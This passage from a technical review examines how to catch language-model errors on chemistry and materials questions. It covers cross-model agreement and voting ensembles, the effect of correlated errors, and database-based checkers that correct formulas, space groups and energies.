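Naik (2024), in *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation*, tested agreement between models on questions for India's civil-service examination, not on chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 multiple-choice questions with answers, and human experts judged 57 of them (73.1%) correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then each received the questions and options and replied with a single letter. The system accepted a question only if all three models chose the same letter.

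| Rule | Accepted cases that were right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.1% | |
| Two models agree | 93.9% | 83.5–97.9% |
| Three models agree | 95.6% | 85.2–98.8% |
| At least two of three agree | 86.9% | 78.4–92.3% |

Naik calls this share precision, but it covers the accepted answers, whereas a detector's precision covers the flagged ones. The intervals are wide because there were few cases. The three-model rule accepted 45, of which two were wrong. The two-model rule's scores are consistent with 49 accepted cases, of which three were wrong, so adding the third model apparently removed one wrong case and three right ones.

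The three-model rule flagged 33 cases. Naik's table lists 14 of them as correctly rejected and 19 as wrongly rejected, but the two numbers must have been swapped, because the rule accepted all but 14 of the 57 right cases. The rule therefore caught 19 of the 21 errors (90% recall), with 58% precision.

The method works only for multiple-choice questions. Naik explains that models phrase longer answers so differently that a program cannot compare them directly. The format also forced the models to choose a letter when none of the options was right. Claude was checking its own questions, so its vote was not independent of the original answer.

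Models could disagree because a question was ambiguous, not only because one of them lacked the facts. They gave different answers about when India's Cabinet Secretariat was established, partly because "established" could mean its formal creation or the start of its work. A question about a band gap could divide models in the same way if it does not specify whether the value should be measured or computed.

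### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, they match on a third of that 4%, or 1.3% of all questions. So when the models agree, they are right 64 / (64 + 1.3) = 98% of the time.

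Now suppose both models are wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those. Each is still right 80% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, different options | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, same option | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| **Right when they agree** | **98%** | **91%** |
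| **First model's errors that disagreement catches** | **93%** | **64%** |

When the models' errors are independent, 54% of the first model's flagged answers are wrong. When the models share errors, this rises to 62% because there are fewer false alarms. To a user who checked only the flagged answers, the detector would seem to have improved, although it now misses more than a third of the errors.

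### How often models share their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. On Helm, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they were choosing at random among the wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

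The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues first reported is lower partly because it covers only self-consistent errors.

How often two models are both wrong depends on their error correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. If both have error rate *e* and the correlation is *ρ*, then

share both wrong = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*).

The 12% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found average correlations of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests, 0.38 on MMLU-Pro and 0.25 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. With a correlation of 0.25, the two models in the example would be right 93% of the time when they agreed.

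A second model still helps more than a second sample from the same model. In another of Chen's experiments, the error correlation was 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Combining three different models was, on average, 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three samples from the best of them.

### Why models make the same mistakes

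Common ancestry is one reason different models make the same errors. On Helm, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, a related text-only model, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Such links are not always public. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.9% of their shared errors, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

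Models from different companies learn from many of the same web pages and papers. If enough of those sources repeat a mistake, such as naming aluminium as the lightest structural metal, several models can learn it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size where they had the data. On Helm, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching errors by about 2 percentage points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by more than 5 points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two answers was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. Perhaps strong models make few careless errors, so most of their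 mistakes are on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

Using a weaker model as the checker causes false alarms. Polat and colleagues measured error rates of 46% for Qwen3-235B and 1% for GPT-5.5. At those rates, if Qwen3-235B checked GPT-5.5's molecular formulas, the two would disagree on at least 45% of them, and at most about 2% of the disagreements would reflect an error by GPT-5.5. Naik also found that a smaller Llama model performed worse as a validator and replaced it with the 405B version.

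Thin coverage of a specialised field in training data may also lead models to the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *MatSciBench* (2025) found that gaps in domain knowledge were among the main causes of materials science errors for all the models in its error analysis, which did not include reasoning models. It did not test whether those gaps led the models to the same wrong answers.

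Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to compare the texts. Two texts that compress much better together than separately share a lot of structure. They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text structure and 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). A user could run the compression comparison without any graded questions.

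### Adding more models

If two models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. Adding a third such model cuts the share that all of them get wrong to 0.8%. Shared errors can remove most of that benefit. For example, if every model fails on the same ninth of the questions and independently gets 10% of the rest wrong, each is still 80% accurate, but two models will both be wrong on 12% of questions. A third model lowers that share only to 11.2%, and no number of similar models can bring it below 11.1%.

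Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine whether this is happening. If three models are each wrong on 20% of questions and every pair is wrong together on 12%, all three could be wrong together on anything from 4% to 12%. Finding the actual figure requires testing the whole group on the same questions, with known answers.

Chen ran such a test on GPQA-Diamond. In multiple-choice form, Chen found no question among 130 that all 52 models missed. When Chen removed the options and had five language models grade the free answers, all the models missed the same 10 of 79 questions, or 13% (95% interval 6–22%). None of those 79 questions had been missed by every model in multiple-choice form. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it is. *BioEVAL* (2026),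 for instance, found only one question among 359 multiple-choice bioengineering questions that all 21 models missed.

However, when models all answer a question wrongly, a detector that checks for agreement will still flag it if their answers differ. Free-form answers leave much more room to differ.

For numerical estimates, a shared error limits what averaging can achieve. If the errors of *N* estimates have the same variance and a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average is only as good as the average of

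*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough estimates of quantities. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones. The models' estimates can also be close together and still far from the truth, because the differences between them do not include the error they share. The same could happen with melting points or solubilities, though the study did not test these.

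### Abstaining when the votes are divided

An ensemble can give no answer when too few of its models agree. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, measure the effect on yield, the share of questions that receive an answer, and trust, the share of those answers that are right. Requiring more votes lowers yield or leaves it unchanged, but it often raises trust.

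In their model, each voter gives the right answer, the most tempting wrong answer, or some other wrong answer. The other wrong answers are too scattered to win a vote. The table applies this to a made-up ensemble of five independent voters. On an ordinary question, each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a 20% chance of giving the tempting wrong answer and a 20% chance of giving another wrong one. On a misleading question, each has a 20% chance of being right and a 60% chance of giving the tempting wrong answer.

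| Votes required | Yield | Trust, ordinary questions only | Trust, one question in five misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 74% | 92% | 75% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 98% | 79% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 99.6% | 80% |

When a fifth of the questions are misleading, a stricter voting rule discards just as many answers but makes the remaining ones only slightly more trustworthy. The models agree on the wrong answer to a misleading question as readily as on the right answer to an ordinary one. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that a larger ensemble does not correct these errors. Extra samples from one model would not correct them either.

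Each experiment used copies of a single model, so the results show the effect of the threshold but not the benefit of using different models. With 50 copies of Llama 3 70B, stricter voting raised trust from 61% to 88% on multiplication problems. With copies of Llama 3 8B applied to 500 heart-ultrasound reports, it raised trust from 70% to 93% for the severity of a leaking mitral valve, and from 94% to 98% for a measure of how well the heart pumps.

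### Combining different detectors

An ensemble can also combine several detectors. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe UQLM, a software package that converts each detector's output to a confidence between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ,

where the weights *w* add up to 1. The user supplies a set of graded answers, and the program searches for the weights and threshold that best separate right answers from wrong ones. If agreement between samples scores 0.9, token probability 0.7 and a judge model 0.5, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined score of 0.76.

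Bouchard and Chauhan tested UQLM on 1,000 questions from each of six sets. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, for identifying which answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro were right. The middle columns give the best detector of each kind.

| Questions | Repeated answers | Token probabilities | Judge model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
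| Web searches (NQ-Open) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| General facts (PopQA) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Bouchard and Chauhan say the combination typically outperforms its components. In these results it beat the best single detector on only one set, tied on two and did slightly worse on three. Its advantage is that users don't have to guess in advance which single detector will do best, since that varied between sets. But anyone with enough graded answers to tune the weights could also use those answers to pick a single detector.

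Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5, the two models tested, are old, and judge models have probably improved since. The strongest commercial models no longer return token probabilities, so the combined detector loses one component. Combining detectors also helps little when they fail on the same answers. If a model is highly confident in a wrong formula, its samples will agree, its token probabilities will be high, and it may well approve the answer when judging its own output.

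Detectors that work in different ways may fail on different claims. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gave the same five sentences of evidence for each scientific claim to a language model and to a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions. With Qwen3 as the language model, the two agreed on 31% of claims and were right on 91% of those. Qwen3 alone was right on about 81% of all claims. Requiring agreement therefore raised accuracy by about 10 points but left more than two-thirds of the claims undecided.

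### The Binghamton voting protocol

Hamed and Rocha (2026), in *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, used an ensemble of seven small open models to match 10,000 symptom phrases written by a language model to a standard medical vocabulary. For each phrase, a search program found the 30 closest terms, and each model chose the best match. This test was narrower than Binghamton University's announcement, which said that two of its researchers may have found a way to eliminate false information that a chatbot delivers with confidence.

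At least four models agreed on 76.85% of the phrases, and two or three agreed on the rest. Hamed and Rocha conclude that the method reduced hallucination to zero, but the result shows only that at least two models chose the same term for every phrase. If seven models chose at random from 30 terms, at least two would agree on 53% of phrases.

Hamed and Rocha also list 20 of the phrases that received only two or three votes and describe their matches as correct, but several look doubtful. The models matched "copper deposition" to "caseation", a form of tissue death, and "copper glycosylation deficit" to "memory impairment". They matched "copper-coloredwillappearinjson", a garbled piece of text, to "darkening of skin". The vote did not test whether a disease causes the symptom the language model had linked to it.

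### What carries over to chemistry and materials

No published test seems to measure how well agreement between different models reveals wrong answers about chemistry or materials. Chen's GPQA results include chemistry questions but combine them with physics and biology. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) compared the values that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted from 30 materials papers. Their outputs matched with an average score of 89% for values stated directly in the text. But Claude read a spall strength (the stress at which a shock wave tears a material apart) of 0.55 gigapascals from one figure, and Gemini read 0.45 from the same figure, so at least one of them must have been wrong. The study treats the overall match as evidence of reliability, but it measured only whether the models agreed.

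Disagreement between models can at least help select answers for expert review, and *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) recommends using it this way. In its tests on biomedical papers, agreement between models also helped expose errors in the human-made reference data.

The arithmetic of shared errors applies in any field, but Naik's 95.6% does not carry over to chemistry, because it depends on how often those models were wrong together on those questions. Agreement may be more informative on open-ended chemistry questions. Two models are very unlikely to write the same wrong molecular formula by chance, whereas two wrong guesses on a four-option question match a third of the time. If two models give the same wrong formula, the error probably has a common cause, and other models may share it.

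A laboratory could measure how often its chosen models are wrong when they agree by asking them about compounds it has already checked. It would have to compare structures as canonical SMILES and numbers within a tolerance, as with repeated answers from one model. The test would also need to be fairly large, because even if 100 agreed answers contained no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

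Asking models to reconsider an answer they agree on may not help unless they also receive evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight answers, apparently from a single model, agreed. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When the model also received retrieved counter-evidence, it changed 14–27% of the wrong answers and 3–6% of the right ones, depending on the question set.

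## Checking formulas, space groups and energies against databases

Databases can provide evidence for or against many claims in chemistry. Polat and colleagues wrote a program that checks the formulas, space groups and energies in a model's answer against database records. When a value doesn't match the record, the program gives the model the recorded value and prompts it to answer again.

They tested it on 528 prompts about molecules and crystals, using Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each prompt stated the conditions that could change the answer, such as the crystal form. The team used PubChem identification numbers to sort the substances into four levels of rarity, from well known to rare or recently reported. PubChem, a free database from the US National Institutes of Health, held 119 million compounds in early 2025 (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *PubChem 2025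 update*). The team finalized the prompts, reference values and checker before grading, and ran every model on every prompt three times.

### One formula through the checker

Suppose a model gives the wrong formula for sotorasib, C30H28F2N6O3. The check runs as follows:

1. The program searches the answer for text patterns that look like molecular formulas, SMILES strings, space groups or numbers with units. It links each one to the nearest named substance, in this case sotorasib. It matches whole words only, so it does not find benzene inside "nitrobenzene".
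2. It checks that the formula is well formed. This one passes, because nothing in its syntax is wrong.
3. It looks up sotorasib in PubChem and finds C30H30F2N6O3. For a crystal, it would look up the space group of the named form.
4. For a property, it would look up a tabulated value. Formation energies and band gaps come from the Materials Project. Dipole moments, which measure how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule, come from CCCBDB, a database at the US standards institute NIST.
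5. Because the two formulas differ, the program flags the claim and gives the model the PubChem formula, and the model writes a new answer.

The program follows fixed rules and contains no language model, so it always gives the same claim the same verdict. Of the claims it could check, it settled 41% by syntax, 49% by looking up an identity and 10% by looking up a property. It could also run a quantum-mechanical calculation as a last resort, but no claim required one. The syntax check provides the weakest evidence, because it can show that a string is malformed but not that a well-formed string describes the right molecule.

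### How much correction reduced errors

Before correction, the team counted 248 errors: 116 in formation energies, 98 in molecular formulas, 16 in space groups, 11 in crystal systems and 7 in dipole moments. Qwen3-235B made 131 of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro made 53, Claude Sonnet 5 made 46 and GPT-5.5 made 18.

The error rate for formulas was 0% for the best-known compounds and 58% for the rarest. Of the 98 wrong formulas, 96 were for compounds in the two rarer groups.

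Correction reduced the error given commitment for formulas from 22% to 4%. It helped most where errors were common, in the weaker models and on the rarer compounds. It made little overall difference for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 because they had fewer errors to correct.

### Why detection limits the method

Polat and colleagues derive a formula that separates the effect of finding errors from the effect of repairing them. Let *e*₀ be the share of claims that are wrong before correction and *e*₁ the share that are wrong afterwards. Four other rates matter:

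- *r*d is the share of wrong claims that the program flags, which is its recall.
- *r*p is the share of those flagged claims that are right after the model rewrites them.
- *φ* is the share of right claims that the program flags by mistake.
- *ρ* is the share of those mistakenly flagged claims that become wrong when the model rewrites them.

A claim can end up wrong in two ways. It may have been wrong from the start, and the program either missed it or flagged it without the model repairing it. The program flags and the model repairs a share *r*d · *r*p of the wrong claims, so *e*₀(1 − *r*d · *r*p) remain. Or the claim may have been right until a false alarm led the model to rewrite it and get it wrong, which happens to (1 − *e*₀)*φρ* of all claims. Adding the two gives

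*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *r*d · *r*p) + (1 − *e*₀)*φρ*.

The formula applies to claims for which the model gives a readable value both before and after correction. For molecular formulas, *e*₀ was 0.22, *r*d was 0.82 and *r*p was 0.97. If false alarms do negligible harm, then

*e*₁ = 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045,

or 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

With perfect repair, the error rate would still be 0.22 × 0.18 = 4.0%, because the program would miss the same 18% of errors. Perfect detection with no change in repair would lower it to 0.22 × 0.03 = 0.7%. Nearly all the remaining errors are therefore ones that the program never flagged. Repair is easy because the model only has to copy a value that the program supplies. That value comes from the same databases the team used for grading, so a high repair rate is little evidence that the model knows chemistry.

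False alarms did more harm for the other kinds of claim. The table uses the team's counts of answers that correction fixed or broke. The numbers of answers that were wrong at first are estimates based on the overall error rates.

| | Formulas | Formation energies | Space groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers compared | 444 | 369 | 258 |
| Wrong at first (estimate) | 96 | 115 | 15 |
| Fixed | 86 | 45 | 5 |
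| Broken | 6 | 18 | 7 |
| Wrong afterwards (estimate) | 16 (4%) | 88 (24%) | 17 (7%) |
| Break-even error rate | 2% | 15% | 8% |

The last row follows from the formula. Correction lowers the error rate only if it fixes more claims than it breaks, which requires

*e*₀ > *φρ* / (*r*d · *r*p + *φρ*).

For formation energies, correction fixed about 39% of the wrong answers and broke about 7% of the right ones. At those rates, correction would make a model less accurate if the model got fewer than about 15% of formation energies wrong. The threshold for formulas is about 2%, and GPT-5.5 got only 1% of them wrong. These thresholds are rough, because a stronger model may break fewer right answers. The small loss on space groups could easily be due to chance.

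### Giving the model every record in advance

A more common approach is to retrieve the reference data for every prompt and add it to the question before the model answers. Polat and colleagues first tested this with perfect retrieval, taking the facts from the same records they used for grading. Only 0.3% of the models' formulas were wrong, but the program found no usable formula in 42% of the answers. Across all questions, the models gave a readable, correct formula about 58% of the time, compared with about 63% without help. The team concludes that correcting only flagged claims works better than this kind of retrieval when every answer is counted.

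Part of the 42% may reflect how the answers were worded rather than a tendency to avoid definite answers. To check this, the team also ran a version in which they instructed the model to restate the reference value as its final answer.

The team then built a more realistic retriever that had to find the records itself, and it found the right PubChem record for all 141 molecules. The models' error rate was 0.2%, and 4.8% of the answers had no usable formula, so the models answered about 95% of the questions correctly. Correcting flagged claims probably gave correct answers to fewer than 80% of the questions, because the program could not read the formula in at least a fifth of the answers. Supplying the record at the start may therefore be the better method for a named molecule that is in PubChem.

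The result was the opposite for crystals. The retriever found a record for 27 of 127 crystals (21%), and the space group was acceptable for 20 of those. It found formation energies for 23 of 101 materials, all within tolerance. The models' error rates hardly changed, but the share of answers without a usable value rose to 59% for space groups and 56% for formation energies. Searching and finding no record was worse than not searching. The models were right on about 63% of all formation-energy questions without the retriever and about 29% with it.

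Correcting only flagged claims also reduces how often the program has to give a model reference data. It supplied a record for 32% of the prompts about formulas, 16% of those about formation energies and 12% of those about space groups. Database lookups probably fall by less, because the program has to look up a record to check many of the claims. Running all the models on all the prompts three times cost about $46 with correction and $26 without.

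### Finding the right record

The realistic retriever failed on crystals because it could not turn some names into formulas and because some formulas led to the wrong crystal form. The lookup of rutile failed for the second reason. The Materials Project lists 46 forms of titanium dioxide, as Gallant, Mrdjenovich and Persson (2026) note in *An Investigation in the Kinetic Persistence of TiO2 Polymorphs*. Anatase has the lowest computed energy, 0.044 eV per atom below rutile, so a search for the most stable form returns it instead of rutile.

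The computed order is partly wrong. The standard method ranks brookite, a third natural form, as more stable than rutile, but more advanced methods rank it as less stable.

The checker's tolerance for formation energies, 0.15 eV per atom, is more than three times the difference between anatase and rutile. A correct formation energy for rutile would therefore usually pass even if it were checked against the anatase record, but a correct space group would not. The same tolerance is too loose for deciding which form is more stable, because two energies could both pass and still be in the wrong order.

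A language model cannot reliably identify the record either. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a hackathon for chemistry and materials science, describes a test in which GPT-5 had to list the Materials Project entries that matched a request. When it wrote the identifiers from memory, its precision was 2.5% and its recall was 0%. The team instead had the model write a formal search query and let the database return the entries. Similarly, a program that searched for molecules using SMILES strings written by a model would often look up the wrong compound, given how often the models that Hu and colleagues tested mistranslated common names.

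Even a correct match may not give a single reference value. *MatQuery* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) grouped records from six materials databases by composition. Band gaps within a group differed by more than 0.5 eV in 31.6% of cases, and formation energies by more than 0.1 eV per atom in 55.7%. Many of these differences reflect different methods, reference energies or structures with the same composition, rather than errors. Still, a checker could accept a claim using one database and reject it using another. Comparing structures would help, but in a pilot test the records contained enough information to do this for only 115 of 300 pairs.

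Reference data also contain mistakes. An audit in *ORCHID* (2026), a study of thermodynamic data, found a wrong value or state in 3 of 110 literature values and 4 of 110 pairs of measured and computed values. In some of the pairs, the computed value was for the wrong crystal form. An error rate of 3% matters when a checker is applied to a strong model. If a model gets 10 of 1,000 claims wrong and 30 of the reference values are wrong, the checker will flag about 30 correct claims and at most 10 wrong ones. Correcting the flagged claims to match the reference data will then replace about 30 right values with wrong ones.

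A new material may have no database record. In *PHYVER*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the evidence instead. Their system extracts the material and its claimed properties from a sentence, generates a plausible atomic structure and adjusts it to a low-energy arrangement. It then calculates properties such as the energy gap, and a language model compares the results with the claim and rates the claim on a five-point scale from false to true. The rating was within one point of an expert's for 70% of claims, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1 without the calculations.

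PHYVER can still calculate the wrong thing. One claim compared phosphorus atoms that sit between silicon atoms with phosphorus atoms that replace silicon atoms. PHYVER calculated only the first structure, so it could not make the comparison.

### Measured values judged against computed ones

The checker flagged the 107 correct band gaps because of a different kind of mismatch. The database records were for the right materials but gave a different quantity. Most materials databases compute band gaps with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how electrons behave in a solid.

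The Materials Project's *Electronic Structure* page compares computed band gaps with measurements for 237 compounds. The computed gaps were too low by an average factor of 1.6, so a material with a measured gap of 3.2 eV would typically have a listed gap of about 2.0 eV. Multiplying every listed value by 1.6 still leaves an average error of 0.6 eV. The database also wrongly lists some insulators as metals, with a gap of zero. Some listed values changed in late 2024, when the project changed how it extracts gaps from its calculations, so the result of a check can depend on when the value was looked up.

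Better calculations reduce the mismatch between calculated and measured band gaps. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (2026) compares band gaps from two versions of DFT with measurements for 752 materials. HSE06, which needs more computation, came closer to the measured values than PBE, the standard version that the Materials Project uses. Measurements do not always give a single reference value either, since 249 of the materials had more than one published measurement.

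Treating computed values as correct has also distorted comparisons between models. Chiang, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMP*, gave GPT-4 access to the Materials Project and graded answers against the same database. For the band gaps of ten common semiconductors, this system had an average error of zero, compared with almost 1 eV for GPT-4 alone. Much of that error probably came from GPT-4 recalling measured values, which are common in the literature, instead of computed ones. Retrieval had a clearer benefit for compounds with three or four elements, because GPT-4 alone gave no band gaps for them.

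Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025), in *AGAPI-Agents*, asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B for properties of materials with and without access to databases and other tools, and compared its answers with experiments. Access reduced the average error by 27% for bulk modulus (resistance to compression) and by 46% for the dielectric constant, but increased it by 40% for band gaps. The model had copied the band gaps from the database exactly, so the whole error came from the database's computed values. The database's average band gap error was 1.42 eV with the standard type of DFT, 0.48 eV with an improved method and 0.27 eV with HSE06, although the last figure is for only six materials.

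For the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, the model sometimes appeared to give a value from its training data instead of the one it had retrieved from the database. That value could be more accurate for well-known materials such as magnesium diboride, for which the database gives 32.7 kelvin and experiments give about 39. But this also means that a value in an answer may not come from the database even when the model has looked it up.

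Polat and colleagues left band gaps out of their main results because no errors remained once they accepted either computed or measured values. The same rule lowered the error rate for formation energies only from 33.7% to 31.3%. But a checker that uses this rule will also accept a computed band gap when the user needs a measured one, for example to choose a material for a solar cell.

### A correct formula and a wrong final answer

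People often need a formula to calculate something else, so the team wrote 52 more tasks whose answers depend on a value the program can check. Half required calculating a molar mass, 14 required identifying which of two compounds has the higher molar mass, and 12 required identifying which phase is more stable.

Checking the formulas and energies did not improve the final answers. Accuracy was 83% before correction and 80% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The program raised flags in 58% of cases, but in an audit of 205 flags, 203 were for claims that had no bearing on the answer. Correction fixed only 28% of the final answers that were wrong because of a wrong formula or energy, and the rewriting made 8% of the right answers wrong. A model can have the right formula for sotorasib and still add up the atomic masses incorrectly.

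The team then extended the check to the final answer. For a molar mass, the program calculated the value from the verified formula and gave it to the model if the model's answer differed.

| Model | Right without checking | Right with the final answer checked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 73% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 100% |
| **All four** | **83%** | **90%** |

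The whole improvement came from Qwen3-235B, which gained 14 right answers. The other three models gained two and lost two between them. GPT-5.5's low score may partly reflect how it wrote its answers, because the team counted an answer with no readable value as wrong.

Once a program has calculated the molar mass, the model's answer is unnecessary. The extended check therefore works best for quantities that ordinary software can already calculate, and it would be harder to apply to a prediction such as whether a reaction will succeed.

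### Values that the program could not read

The program can check only the claims it recognises. It recognises C9H8O4 as a formula but not C₉H₈O₄, because its text patterns do not include subscript characters. It therefore wrongly counts an answer that contains only the second form as an abstention. Formation energies had a similar problem, because some answers used a typographic minus sign instead of a hyphen.

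Values that the checker fails to read correctly limit how many errors it can find, and they can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If a model gives a correct value in a form that the checker misreads, the checker marks it as wrong and asks for a new answer. When the model repeats the same value in a readable form, the checker counts a correction, although the model was right both times.

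This happened when the team tried the method on 35 physical constants. Accuracy seemed to rise from 84% to 99%. A line-by-line audit then found that about 23 of the 29 apparent errors were correct values that the program had misread. For example, a model had written the charge of the electron as 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the program had dropped the exponent. Once the team fixed the program, accuracy rose from 95.0% before correction to 95.7% after it.

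A few real errors remained. Qwen3-235B left out the factor of 10⁻⁸ in the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates. But Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had started with every constant right, so correction could only lower their scores, which fell to 97% and 94%. One cause was an outdated reference value for the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which depends on a choice of standard pressure. In a rerun with corrected reference values, correction made two right answers wrong, down from seven.

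The audit raised the possibility that the improvement on molecular formulas was also false. If it were, rewriting should have made many formulas readable that the program could not read before. The program missed 23.8% of answers because of subscripts before correction and 24.1% afterwards, so a change in readability cannot explain the fall in errors from 22% to 4%. The team also checked by hand every formula that the program had marked as wrong before correction, to make sure the program had not misread it.

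### Half-lives of isotopes

The team applied the lesson to a third subject, the half-lives of 63 radioactive isotopes, with reference values from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An early version of the program misread numbers with commas and powers of ten, which would have made the initial error rate appear to be 40%, but the team fixed this before grading. With the fixed program, the error given commitment was 11.3% before correction and zero afterwards. The table shows accuracy over all questions, counting unreadable answers as wrong.

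| Isotopes | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 15 | 98% | 99% |
| Common or in practical use | 16 | 95% | 99% |
| Rare | 16 | 88% | 90% |
| Superheavy or exotic | 16 | 44% | 76% |
| **All** | **63** | **81%** | **91%** |

As with molecular formulas, most of the improvement came from the rarest group. After correction, every half-life the program could read in that group was right, so it must have found no usable value in the remaining 24% of answers.

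The leading models also had errors to correct here. Accuracy rose from 88% to 99% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 82% to 93% for GPT-5.5 and from 70% to 85% for Qwen3-235B. The team ran thirteen significance tests in the study. Of these three gains, only Qwen3-235B's passes the strictest adjustment for that number of tests, so the team calls the other two suggestive.

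## Checking a model's reasoning against the molecule itself

A database lookup can't check claims about a newly designed molecule, because the database has no record of it. But many claims about a molecule concern only its structure, and a program can check those for any molecule whose SMILES string it can read. The same check works on a model's written reasoning, where a chemist would look for reasons to trust the answer. Li, Ren and colleagues ran such a check on about 64,000 responses from four released models in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*.

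### Matching a pattern on a molecule

RDKit checks whether a molecule contains a carboxylic acid group by searching its graph of atoms and bonds for a pattern written in SMARTS, an extension of SMILES that describes parts of molecules. A common pattern for this group is `[CX3](=O)[OX2H1]`, which describes a carbon with three neighbours, including a double-bonded oxygen and a second oxygen that carries a hydrogen.

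Aspirin, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, has two carbons with a double bond to oxygen. The first is part of an ester, not a carboxylic acid, because its other oxygen is bonded to the ring and has no hydrogen. The second is also bonded to an OH group, so the claim that aspirin contains a carboxylic acid is true. A claim that it contains a phenol would be false, because no oxygen on the ring carries a hydrogen.

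The result depends on how the pattern defines the group. The pattern above does not match the sodium salt of aspirin, because the acid has lost its hydrogen, although a chemist might still loosely call the group a carboxylic acid. *MolGVR* (2026), a system that writes molecules from descriptions, has separate patterns for carboxylic acids and carboxylates. It also checks ring systems, the number of atoms of each element, stereocentres, salts and charges.

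Language models often make mistakes about features of a molecule's structure that software gets right almost by definition. The best of the 38 open models in *MolecularIQ* answered 47.5% of its questions about molecular structure correctly.

The checker that Li, Ren and colleagues built first searches the reasoning for the names and synonyms of functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule. It then looks for each group in the structures in the question, the molecule the model gives as its answer and, where the task has one, the reference molecule. It counts a claim as fabricated only if the group is absent from all of them. In one response, Chem-R, a chemistry model with 8 billion parameters, described nitrogen atoms in its reasoning but then gave the correct molecule, which contains no nitrogen.

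This definition is lenient. If a model wrongly puts an ester in its answer and mentions the ester in its reasoning, the claim counts as supported.

One of the researchers reviewed 257 of the claims the program found and judged that it had extracted 249 (96.9%) correctly. Nobody counted the claims it missed, so its recall is unknown.

### Right answers with invented groups

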